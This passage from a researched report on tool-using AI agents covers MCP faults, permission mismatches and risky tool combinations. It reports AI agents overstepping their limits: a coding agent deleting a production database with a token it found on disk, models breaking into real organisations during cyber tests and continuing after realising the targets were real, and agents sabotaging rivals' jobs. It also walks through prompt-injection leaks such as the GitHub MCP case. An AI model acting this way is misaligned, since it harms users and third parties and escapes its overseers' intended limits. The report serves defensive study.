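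Mismatched formats caused another 49 bugs. LangChain's parser required the model to label its thoughts and actions in a set way. One user connected a model that replied with a greeting instead, and the run crashed. The user's bug report drew 81 comments, the most active discussion in the collection. Codex and Gemini CLI had few problems of this kind, plausibly because the same company designed each one's model and harness.

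Fixing one problem with long results can cause another. A CrewAI agent that needed a single database record retrieved ten thousand, overflowed the model's context and crashed. If the harness had trimmed the result, the agent would not have crashed, but it could have failed silently, as in the EMDB and Codex cases. Users and maintainers disagreed about whether some of the 255 bugs called for a better harness or a better model.

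### Where exchanges with MCP servers break

On the far side of the exchange is the server that runs the tool. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, classified 833 fault reports from public MCP projects into 11 categories. Three of them cover 58% of the reports:

- **Tools (192 reports).** The server fails to list a tool properly, runs it incorrectly or loses its result. Some servers reply that a call succeeded when the tool had failed.
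- **Data and schema (147).** The data do not match the declared format, or they match it and still break an assumption in the receiving code. In one project, an AI service returned an empty value where text normally appears. The interface permitted this, but the next piece of code expected text and failed.
- **State and configuration (143).** The server loses track of a session, returns stale data or ignores a setting. A user of one project turned off the logging of responses, but the logs still contained them because a second component that shared the same code had the setting turned on.

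Faults in message transport and the basic protocol were less common. MCP therefore seems to deliver most messages in an acceptable form, and more of the reported faults involve how servers handle messages and what the messages contain. One server for programming notebooks returned valid JSON in which every character of the program was on a separate line. A note-storage server returned an empty result when a path contained an underscore, although matching notes existed and the same kind of path worked with a hyphen.

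Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers. Of these, 73% were familiar with faults in running tools, and 67% had seen results go wrong after the tool had finished. The researchers invited about 1,200 people, so those who replied may have had more trouble than most, or more interest in the subject.

A second taxonomy, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), started with 3,282 bug reports from projects that contain an MCP server written in Python. Only 407, or about one in eight, concerned MCP itself. Most of the problems in such projects are ordinary software bugs. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly found that 80 of the 100 candidate reports and changes in a trial sample were general programming problems.

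Neither collection measures how often an MCP call fails. Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports to find a wide variety of faults. Both teams relied on public reports, so faults that companies fixed privately are missing. Silent faults are probably under-represented too.

### What a schema check can catch

A schema lists the fields that a message may or must contain and the type of each. It can also set permitted values, ranges and patterns, such as a date format. Software can check every call against the schema before running the tool, and every reply before the model reads it.

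This catches many errors. A schema that required the name of the other agent would have stopped the faulty CrewAI call before the tool ran. Gemini CLI's maintainers fixed a similar crash by rejecting file-read requests that did not specify a path. Checking replies helps too. The note-keeping server once produced a reply with missing fields and a badly formatted date, and the check rejected it with an explicit error. The user got no answer but knew that something had gone wrong. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that the software kits for building MCP servers validate tool inputs by default, so that developers don't have to remember to do it.

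But a type check would accept all three values, because five is a valid quantity of rice bags, "2023FY" is a valid period, and 52 million is a valid number of tokens. According to tianpan.co, some programming languages can prevent such errors within a program. In F#, a programmer can give numbers units, and the program will not compile if it adds cents to dollars. That protection ends when the program sends the amount to another system as JSON, because the number is sent without its unit.

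Designers can put some of the meaning into the structure of a tool's inputs and outputs. A field called "amount_in_cents" is clearer than one called "amount", and a payment tool can require a currency code alongside the number. If Daloopa's tool asked for the first and last day of a period instead of a label, an agent would not need to know how the company names its years. A search tool can return the total number of matches with each batch of rows, so the agent could see that 1,000 rows were not all of them. Singh and colleagues also want tools to disclose their limits in machine-readable form.

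These measures make a mistake less likely or easier to spot, but the model still has to choose the value. It can put 50 in a field for cents when the price is 50 dollars, just as Qwen3-4B sent the wrong century to a tool whose documentation gave the rule. An upper limit on payments would stop only the largest errors. To catch smaller ones, the software has to compare the value with something else, such as the original order or the balance before the purchase.

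Strict checks can reject correct answers. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, a strict parser accepted only 0.5% of Mistral Small 4's answers in scientific notation. Rewriting the answers with a fixed rule showed that 99.6% contained the right value. An agent using the strict parser would have appeared almost incapable of a task its model could do.

One LangChain component prompted the model for YES or NO, and the model returned "Not relevant (NO)". The maintainers loosened the parser to accept that reply. This recovers the right answer here, but a parser that searches for NO anywhere in a sentence can also find it in an answer that means yes.

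## How do mismatched permissions cause harm?

An agent can make a tool call with the right values in the right units that nobody meant it to make. The receiving service typically checks only whether the agent's credential is valid and covers that kind of action. The call can cause harm if the credential permits more than the person who made the request is allowed to do, or more than they intended.

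### Hardy's compiler

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) retells the classic example, which comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. A Fortran compiler was stored in a privileged directory called SYSX and had permission to write there because it kept a file of usage statistics in it. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

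The operating system correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX, and the compiler put its output where the user had asked. The compiler should have opened the statistics file on its own authority and the debugging file on the user's, but the system had no way to separate the two kinds of authority. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Gallo's modern definition of a confused deputy has four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right as a result. The definition doesn't require malice, so an honest user who mistyped a file name could also confuse the compiler. With an agent, the "user" can be anyone whose text reaches the model. The outsider in EchoLeak could not read the company's files, but Copilot could, and the outsider's email caused it to do so.

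Gallo proposes passing rights along with each request. Let C₀ be the set of rights behind the original request, and Cᵢ the set available at step i. Each step may drop rights but never add any, so Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. No later step can therefore use a right that was missing at the start. Under this rule, the compiler could not have opened the billing file for that user. The proof assumes that each step carries unforgeable evidence of which request caused it, but Gallo leaves how to produce that evidence to other work. Producing it is likely to be difficult in an agent, because the model's output can depend on anything in its context.

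### Permission and intention

The four conditions leave out cases where the user has the right to take the action. For example, a company's founder may be entitled to delete its database, but a founder who asks an agent to repair a test system hasn't asked it to delete anything.

An agent's abilities depend on its tools and on every credential it can reach, including a password that somebody left in a file. A credential's permissions depend on the choices somebody made when creating it. The user usually means to authorise less than the agent can do or the credential permits, and often nobody has written down what the user meant to authorise.

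Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. They want software to check authorisation at each tool call, because the user, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different parties.

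*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical permission from delegation. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even if the system allowed it. Access-control software enforces permission, while delegation depends on process and convention. Permissions also tend to follow roles and change slowly, whereas assignments can change hourly.

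Gallo's model can represent this gap because C₀ can contain only some of the user's rights, which the user selects with each request. But a request like "fix the login problem" doesn't specify which rights it needs, so someone or something has to infer them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

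PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway's reply came from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence:

1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that a credential did not match.
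2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account.
4. The agent sent a deletion request to Railway's API with this token. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane says this took nine seconds.
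5. The volume held the production data. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

| Part | What it did | Limit that was missing or did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chose a destructive step without checking what it would affect | Written rules against guessing and against unrequested destructive commands |
| Coding tool | Ran the command | Guardrails that Cursor advertised against destructive actions |
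| Credential | Gave access to everything in the account | A restriction to domain management, which Crane had assumed |
| API | Deleted the volume immediately | The 48-hour delay that already applied in Railway's dashboard |
| Backup design | Removed the visible backups along with the volume | A separate delay for backups, which Railway added later |

The credential and the API worked as Railway had designed them. Abdelwahab says the API had always been supposed to run an authenticated request, which suited the scripts that programmers use to release software. The model's deletion is harder to excuse because the user had not asked for it, however broad the token was.

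It is less clear why the model chose deletion. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model generates such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, so it may not describe what produced the action. One rule the agent quoted covered only git, a program for tracking changes to code, so the deletion violated the rule's intent more clearly than its wording. When Tom's Hardware reported the data's recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor, the coding tool, or from Anthropic.

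Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that would have allowed only changes to domains. If PocketOS had chosen a token limited to its production environment, the agent might still have been able to delete the volume.

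The first reports of permanent loss were wrong. In the Saturday post, Crane said that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane also complained that day that Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. Railway then recovered the database from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that both companies confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

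Public records of the PocketOS deletion still conflict. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April and mentions the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, reports significant data loss but omits the recovery. A researcher who relied only on that entry when counting incidents would overstate the harm, although the rental companies spent a weekend without their records.

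### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models doing these exercises had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, with the same cause.

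One party had described a limit that the other had not built, much like the trading tool whose description included an approval step that didn't exist. A model that trusted the prompt had some reason to treat everything it reached as part of the exercise, and the prompt did not restrict where the model could look. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of alignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

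The details only partly fit that explanation. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet it was using wasn't real, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model also broke into a company's system, but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

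All three models had received the same false assurance, so the assurance alone cannot explain why only one of them stopped. But the exercises differed, and Anthropic cautions that the comparison was not controlled. By the end of August, the company had changed its emphasis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, in addition to the security failure. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The later judgement deserves more weight because it followed a closer study of the incidents and was less convenient for the company.

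A separate case is further evidence that interface faults alone don't explain the harm. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The model's permissions again allowed more than the institute intended, but this time the institute had switched on the access deliberately; nobody had connected the machines by mistake. The models in all of these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

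### Do models keep to an assignment that nothing enforces?

Kanchi tested this in a controlled experiment where two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each agent could cancel the other's jobs, but its written assignment covered only its own. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's work, and whether the agent was told what the interference would achieve. Three models each did 52 runs under all eight combinations.

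No agent interfered when the list of options left out interference, although the tool for it was available throughout. When the agents were competing, saw interference on the list and were told its payoff, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. The agents had the same permissions in every condition, so broad permissions made the harm possible but were not enough to cause it.

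The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes of an attack in which earlier models interfered about nine times in ten. Kanchi designed the environments to make interference profitable, so these figures don't show how often agents overstep in real work. They do suggest that how an agent's menu of actions is written can affect its behaviour even when its permissions stay the same.

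### Limiting tools and checking calls

Railway encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. The server has a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab says that an agent therefore can't go rogue there. This claim is too strong, because a fixed set only limits which tools an agent can call. An agent with a refund tool, for example, can still refund the wrong customer.

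Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the choice of tools "capability gating". Per-call authorisation checks whether a particular user may make a particular call with particular arguments. A schema cannot check this, because an attacker's account number fits the required format just as a supplier's does.

Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of three projects: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against fixed rules before running it and refuses calls that fail.

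LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the types of action and what the key can access, but it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. These are documented designs that leave the check to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a specific vulnerability. Stripe's remote server, which was outside the audit, may add its own checks.

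To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. In a mock payment system, the change went through. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own program, refused the identical call. It asks four questions:

1. Does the policy cover this tool?
2. Are restricted values, such as account numbers, on the approved list?
3. If money is involved, is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
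4. If a repeat would do damage, does the call come with a trusted key that identifies it, so that the software can recognise a duplicate?

ScopeGate refuses the call if any answer is no or if the check itself produces an error. People have to write the policy and prevent the model from changing it. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, an attacker who controlled the model could also approve the payment.

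ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to try. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. An earlier version, however, accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount, because it only checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for this value.

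The check matters because models attempt such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, planted text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The trials ran in a sandbox, so these figures measure attempts rather than actual theft.

The audit's main finding is easy to verify because the code is public. The evidence for ScopeGate is weaker because one person built it, wrote the prepared attacks and ran the tests. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to tell how often such rules would block ordinary work, such as a company's first payment to a new supplier.

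ScopeGate could have protected PocketOS only if the agent's commands had to pass through it. The agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found on disk, so only the tool that ran the command, Railway or the token's limits could have blocked it. Rules that check one call at a time can also miss harm from a sequence of individually permitted calls.

Correctly enforced permissions can still allow some harm. In Kanchi's second environment, agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot. Two defences blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from about 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still push the other out of the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit. Neither defence detected this.

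### Narrow credentials and user confirmation

A narrow credential limits the harm even if the model makes a terrible decision and the harness passes it on. But somebody must know beforehand what access the task will require. Kanchi argues that no organisation rewrites its access policies for every task, and that permissions matched to single tasks are unachievable at scale. This may be too pessimistic where software can issue short-lived tokens automatically. However, the short-lived tokens from Railway's MCP server cover whole projects, which is much broader than one request.

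Services could also ask the user. Crane wants them to carry out destructive actions only after a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to the owner by text message. This would probably have stopped the deletion if the message had made clear that the volume held production data. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the user would have learned very little from a dialog box that repeated it.

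Confirmation requests also become less useful when they are frequent. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day and one call in 2,000 is harmful. A user who has to confirm every call will see a harmful one about once every ten days, after approving some 2,000 harmless ones. By then most people will be approving calls out of habit, which is known as confirmation fatigue. The habit is reasonable in a way, since "approve" is almost always the right answer. The problem is worse when the dialog hides part of the call, as Huang and colleagues found in some MCP clients. Users may eventually turn the requests off.

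Designers can have agents ask for approval only on tool calls that need judgment. Fixed rules could approve small payments to known suppliers, refuse transfers above the limit and require a person's approval only for payments to new accounts. Railway's dashboard can collect several changes and show them together before any takes effect, so the user reviews one list instead of approving each change separately.

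Railway's main fix was to extend the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Nobody has to be watching when the call is made, but somebody has to notice the mistake within two days. If the deletion takes down a live database, customers will complain almost immediately, but people may not miss an old archive until the delay has run out. If an email discloses private data, the disclosure can't be undone once someone reads it.

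## How can tools that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Telephone engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Call waiting tells a subscriber who is already talking that someone else is ringing. Call forwarding can send a caller to another number when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both, the exchange has two conflicting rules for the same call. This kind of conflict, between functions that work well alone, is called a feature interaction.

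*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the computer security version of this problem to a proof by McCullough. He proved that two systems can each prevent secret data from affecting what outsiders see, yet fail to do so once connected. Researchers later looked for similar problems among Android apps, in one case across 13 million pairs. In AI agents, the connected parts are tools, and the model decides during the task which ones to connect.

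### A secret copied and then published

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak with no attacker. A user asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and then asks it to publish the whole project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The file contains a private API key, which works like a password for another service, and the agent publishes it with everything else. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku but don't report how often.

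The user asked for both actions and had the right to take them. A check on the first call would show a user copying their own file, and a check on the second would show the same user publishing their own project. Neither would reveal that the project now contained a key unless it also examined the files.

Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy could prevent this only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, which users would soon disable. Their claim is a little too strong, because software can search outgoing data for keys. GitHub (2025) added such a scan to its MCP server for tool calls that involve public repositories (stores of project files). But the agent in this example used Git directly, so a scan inside the MCP server would not have detected the key.

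### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a leak involving an attacker. A test user with one public repository and several private ones had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers planted an instruction in a bug report on the public repository, where anyone can post one.

When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, the agent followed the planted text. It copied information from the private repositories into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

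heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstration did not rely on a bug in the server. The agent could read the private repositories because it was working through the user's account. Reading bug reports, reading private files and proposing changes are all things the server is meant to do. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many choose "always allow" and stop watching.

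GitHub added its scan for secrets three months later, but it would probably have missed this leak because a salary doesn't look like a key. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another.

### Why separate checks are not enough

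A review of one tool can establish what it reads and what it can do, but not what data it will receive, because that depends on which calls the model makes first. Private data reaches a public page through at least two calls, so a check that looks at one call without its history may miss the problem.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested this with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They separate three ways in which a combination can cause harm:

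- **Capability flow.** One skill finds a target and another acts on it. Attacks almost never succeeded with one skill alone, but reached 33.6% when the agent had both.
- **Trust transfer.** One skill reports that something is safe, and the agent then installs it. With such an endorsement, harmful installations exceeded 80% on most of the models.
- **Authorisation confusion.** The agent treats advice or an audit finding as permission. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

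Part of the difference in the first test comes from its design, because a skill that can only find files cannot change them. The rise in approvals is smaller but perhaps more informative, because the agent could approve the request in both conditions.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also examined existing software, covering 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, and confirmed 365 security flaws, of which 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. A reviewer who tested each tool separately would have missed those 302. The study's program was built to look for chains of tools, so the share among all flaws is probably different.

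### How many combinations are there?

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. Order matters because reading a private file and then posting a message can leak the file, but posting before reading cannot. Adding a tool creates 2n more pairs, because the new tool can come before or after each of the existing n tools.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered sequences of three |
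|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 32 | 992 | 29,760 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |

Checking every pair of tools would still not be enough. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three parts of a network, A, B and C. One tool may run in A or B, another in B or C, and a third in A or C. Any two of these tools can run in the same part, but no part allows all three.

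Most pairs of tools are harmless. A pair can leak data only if the first tool reads something private and the second can send it out, so a calculator followed by a unit converter poses no privacy risk. Suppose that 4 of an agent's 32 tools read private data and 3 others send data out. Then only 4 × 3 = 12 of the 992 ordered pairs, or about 1.2%, can leak data in this way.

Wang and colleagues roughly measured how often combining two skills creates a risk that neither has alone. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry, ClawHub, and used a scanner to look for ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They excluded 869 skills that had a risky combination by themselves. The other 651 form 211,575 unordered pairs, and the scanner flagged 22.25% of these pairs.

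Most of the flags were false alarms. Two language models and then a person reviewed a sample of 200, and after weighting, about 18% were judged to be correct. From this, the researchers project that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. The projection depends on an assumption about pairs that match several combinations, and it leaves out the 869 skills with the broadest abilities, so the share of risky pairs in a real collection could be higher.

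If 4% of pairs are risky, a user who picked 20 of these skills at random would have 190 pairs and could expect about eight risky ones. So most agents with many skills can contain a risky pair even though most pairs are harmless.

A risky pair of skills doesn't guarantee harm, because the model still has to use it. Wang and colleagues asked six models outright to download and run a script. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials when they had a risky pair and in 17 of 18 when they had no skills. Skills affect what an agent can do, but in this test whether it agreed depended more on the request and the model.

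### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test than checking every pair. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

The rule forbids combining all three. In the GitHub demonstration, a single server supplied them all. An email tool can do the same if it both reads and sends messages. The route by which data leaves can also be hard to spot, as with the image in EchoLeak.

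Willison notes that vendors fixed most of the earlier leaks in their own products by blocking the way data got out. But they can't do this for people who assemble their own set of tools, which MCP encourages. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

This rule prevents a lot of useful work. It forbids an assistant that reads messages from strangers, looks up the answers in private files and replies, which is what many people want. It also would not have stopped the leak of the copied API key, which needed no untrusted content. And it does not cover harms other than data theft, such as planted text that makes an agent delete files.

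### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers some of these other harms. It borrows its name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, under which browser code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
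- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, the rule doesn't allow the agent to work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft.

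Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. The last column below gives examples of what their users would lose.

| Agent | Property restricted | How | Work it can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | C | A person confirms every booking or payment | Book a cheap seat while the user is asleep |
| Web research assistant | B | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins | Read a site that requires the user's account |
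| Internal coding agent | A | Software filters material by who wrote it | Act on a bug report from an unknown customer |

An agent can sometimes recover part of this by changing its properties during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, because the untrusted text remains in its context.

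The Rule of Two would have required approval for Lobstar Wilde's transfer, since a stranger's message led an agent with its own wallet to send money. But it would have allowed an agent with properties B and C to publish the copied key. It would apparently have allowed the PocketOS deletion too, since neither published account mentions untrusted input. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. The rule is best understood as a minimum standard for limiting prompt injection.

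### Checking the whole set of tools

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft propose that software check all the tools together before a session begins. Each tool comes with a policy that includes how sensitive its data may be and whether it sends data out. The session follows the strictest limit set for any of its tools, so adding a tool can never loosen the rules.

They applied this to 32 tools, including those of a typical coding agent. The strict mode lets tools work together only if they have the same sensitivity level. It rejected 71.0% of pairs and 90.7% of groups of three. A looser mode lets levels mix but keeps anything above "public" away from tools that send data out. It rejected 32.5% of pairs and 47.4% of groups of three. In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with all the others.

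Schneider and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that users can recover from an unnecessary block but not from a leak. They counted combinations but did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could still finish. An assistant that can't look anything up in a company wiki before sending an email would not be very useful.

### ChainCaps: limits that travel with the data

The same two tools can be safe with one document and unsafe with another, so it makes sense to attach the limits to the data. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to prevent "permission laundering", in which a series of permitted calls sends restricted data somewhere it should not go. In the paper's example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list.

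ChainCaps gives each piece of data a budget, meaning the set of destinations and actions it may still reach. When tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the limit on that tool's outputs. Suppose that the agent may only display the salaries, but may display or email the industry figures. It may then only display the summary, and ChainCaps blocks the email. An intersection cannot contain anything that is missing from one of its parts, so no further rewriting or combining can restore the permission to send it. An exception requires a signed token that works once.

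ChainCaps is a form of information-flow control. Like FIDES, it has to treat anything the model has read as a possible influence on the model's output, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and tightens that budget each time the model reads something more restricted.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 tasks that contained an attack and 26 harmless ones. Each model did every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. The attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks with ChainCaps.

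ChainCaps blocks more harmless work when that work mixes restricted and public data in more complicated ways. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of hard but harmless scenarios, or 20% if it reset the context's budget between tasks. The tasks also concentrated on dangerous combinations, so the success rates without ChainCaps don't measure how often ordinary agents leak data.

The results depend even more on the manifests, the files that specify where data may go and what each tool can do. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish. With manifests written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let half of the harmless tasks finish.

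Most of the attacks that still succeeded used routes that ChainCaps could not fully monitor, such as a script that the agent wrote and ran later. ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so it can track only the data that passes through it. It could therefore miss the copied API key. Even if a manifest barred publication of the configuration file, the agent might copy the file with a shell command, and its contents would never pass through the proxy.

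## Which hazards belong to no single developer?

When a coding agent copied a private API key into a new project and then published the project, every tool did what its maker intended. A user reporting the problem would have had to choose among the model's developer, the harness's developer and GitHub, and each could reasonably have said that one of the others was responsible.

Responsibility for such a hazard involves four questions: who can see it, who can fix it, who bears the loss, and who is legally answerable, meaning a court or regulator could make them pay or change something. The manufacturer of a simple product can often see a hazard, fix it and be held legally answerable for it, while someone else bears the loss. An agent's parts come from several suppliers, so each question can have a different answer.

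| Hazard | Who could see it | Who could fix it | Who would bear the loss | Who might be legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft and outside researchers | Microsoft | The customer, and people named in its files | Microsoft under its contract, the customer under data protection law |
| Poisoned tool description | The harness developer, the directory that lists the tool, or a user who reads the full text | Each of them, in part | The user | The attacker, if anyone can find them |
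| Trading tool without its promised approval step | Anyone who reads the code | The tool's author | The user whose orders go through | Perhaps the author, though open-source licences usually disclaim liability |
| Search capped at 1,000 rows | The database's operator, and programmers who know the limit | The operator or the wrapper's author | The scientist, and anyone who relies on the count | Probably nobody |
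| PocketOS deletion | Railway and PocketOS, each in part | Railway, Cursor or PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers | Depends on their contracts |
| API key copied, then published | Whoever follows both steps | The harness developer or the user | The user | Usually nobody else |

The last column is tentative because contracts and national laws differ.

EchoLeak is the simplest case, since Microsoft ran the whole product and could change it on its own. In the PocketOS case, Railway knew what its tokens allowed, and PocketOS could have found out that one was in a file the agent could read. Someone would have needed both facts to see that the agent could delete the production database.

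### Five reports, all rejected

Shaikh and Montaruli reported what they had found about poisoned and changing tool descriptions before they published their tests. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them for different reasons:

- **The maintainers of MCP's software development kit** received a report about tools that change after approval. They replied that the protection is for the host application to review tool calls, and that a notification under the attacker's control would not provide it.
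- **LangChain** received two reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and is the wrong place for validation. The second said that a function skipped the check of tool inputs against their schema, and LangChain answered that the function was working as intended.
- **Microsoft** received a report about its AutoGen framework. It replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.
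- **deepset**, which makes the Haystack framework, called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration. It expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

The kit's maintainers have a point about the notification. LangChain's first answer is also defensible, because a library that passes text on unchanged is predictable. If several layers each rewrote descriptions, a developer would struggle to tell what the model had read.

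The view that deployers must vet their servers follows long-standing software practice. A company that installs a library accepts the risk of running someone else's code. Only the deployer knows what data the agent will hold and which other tools it will have, so no framework developer could decide for the deployer that a particular server is acceptable.

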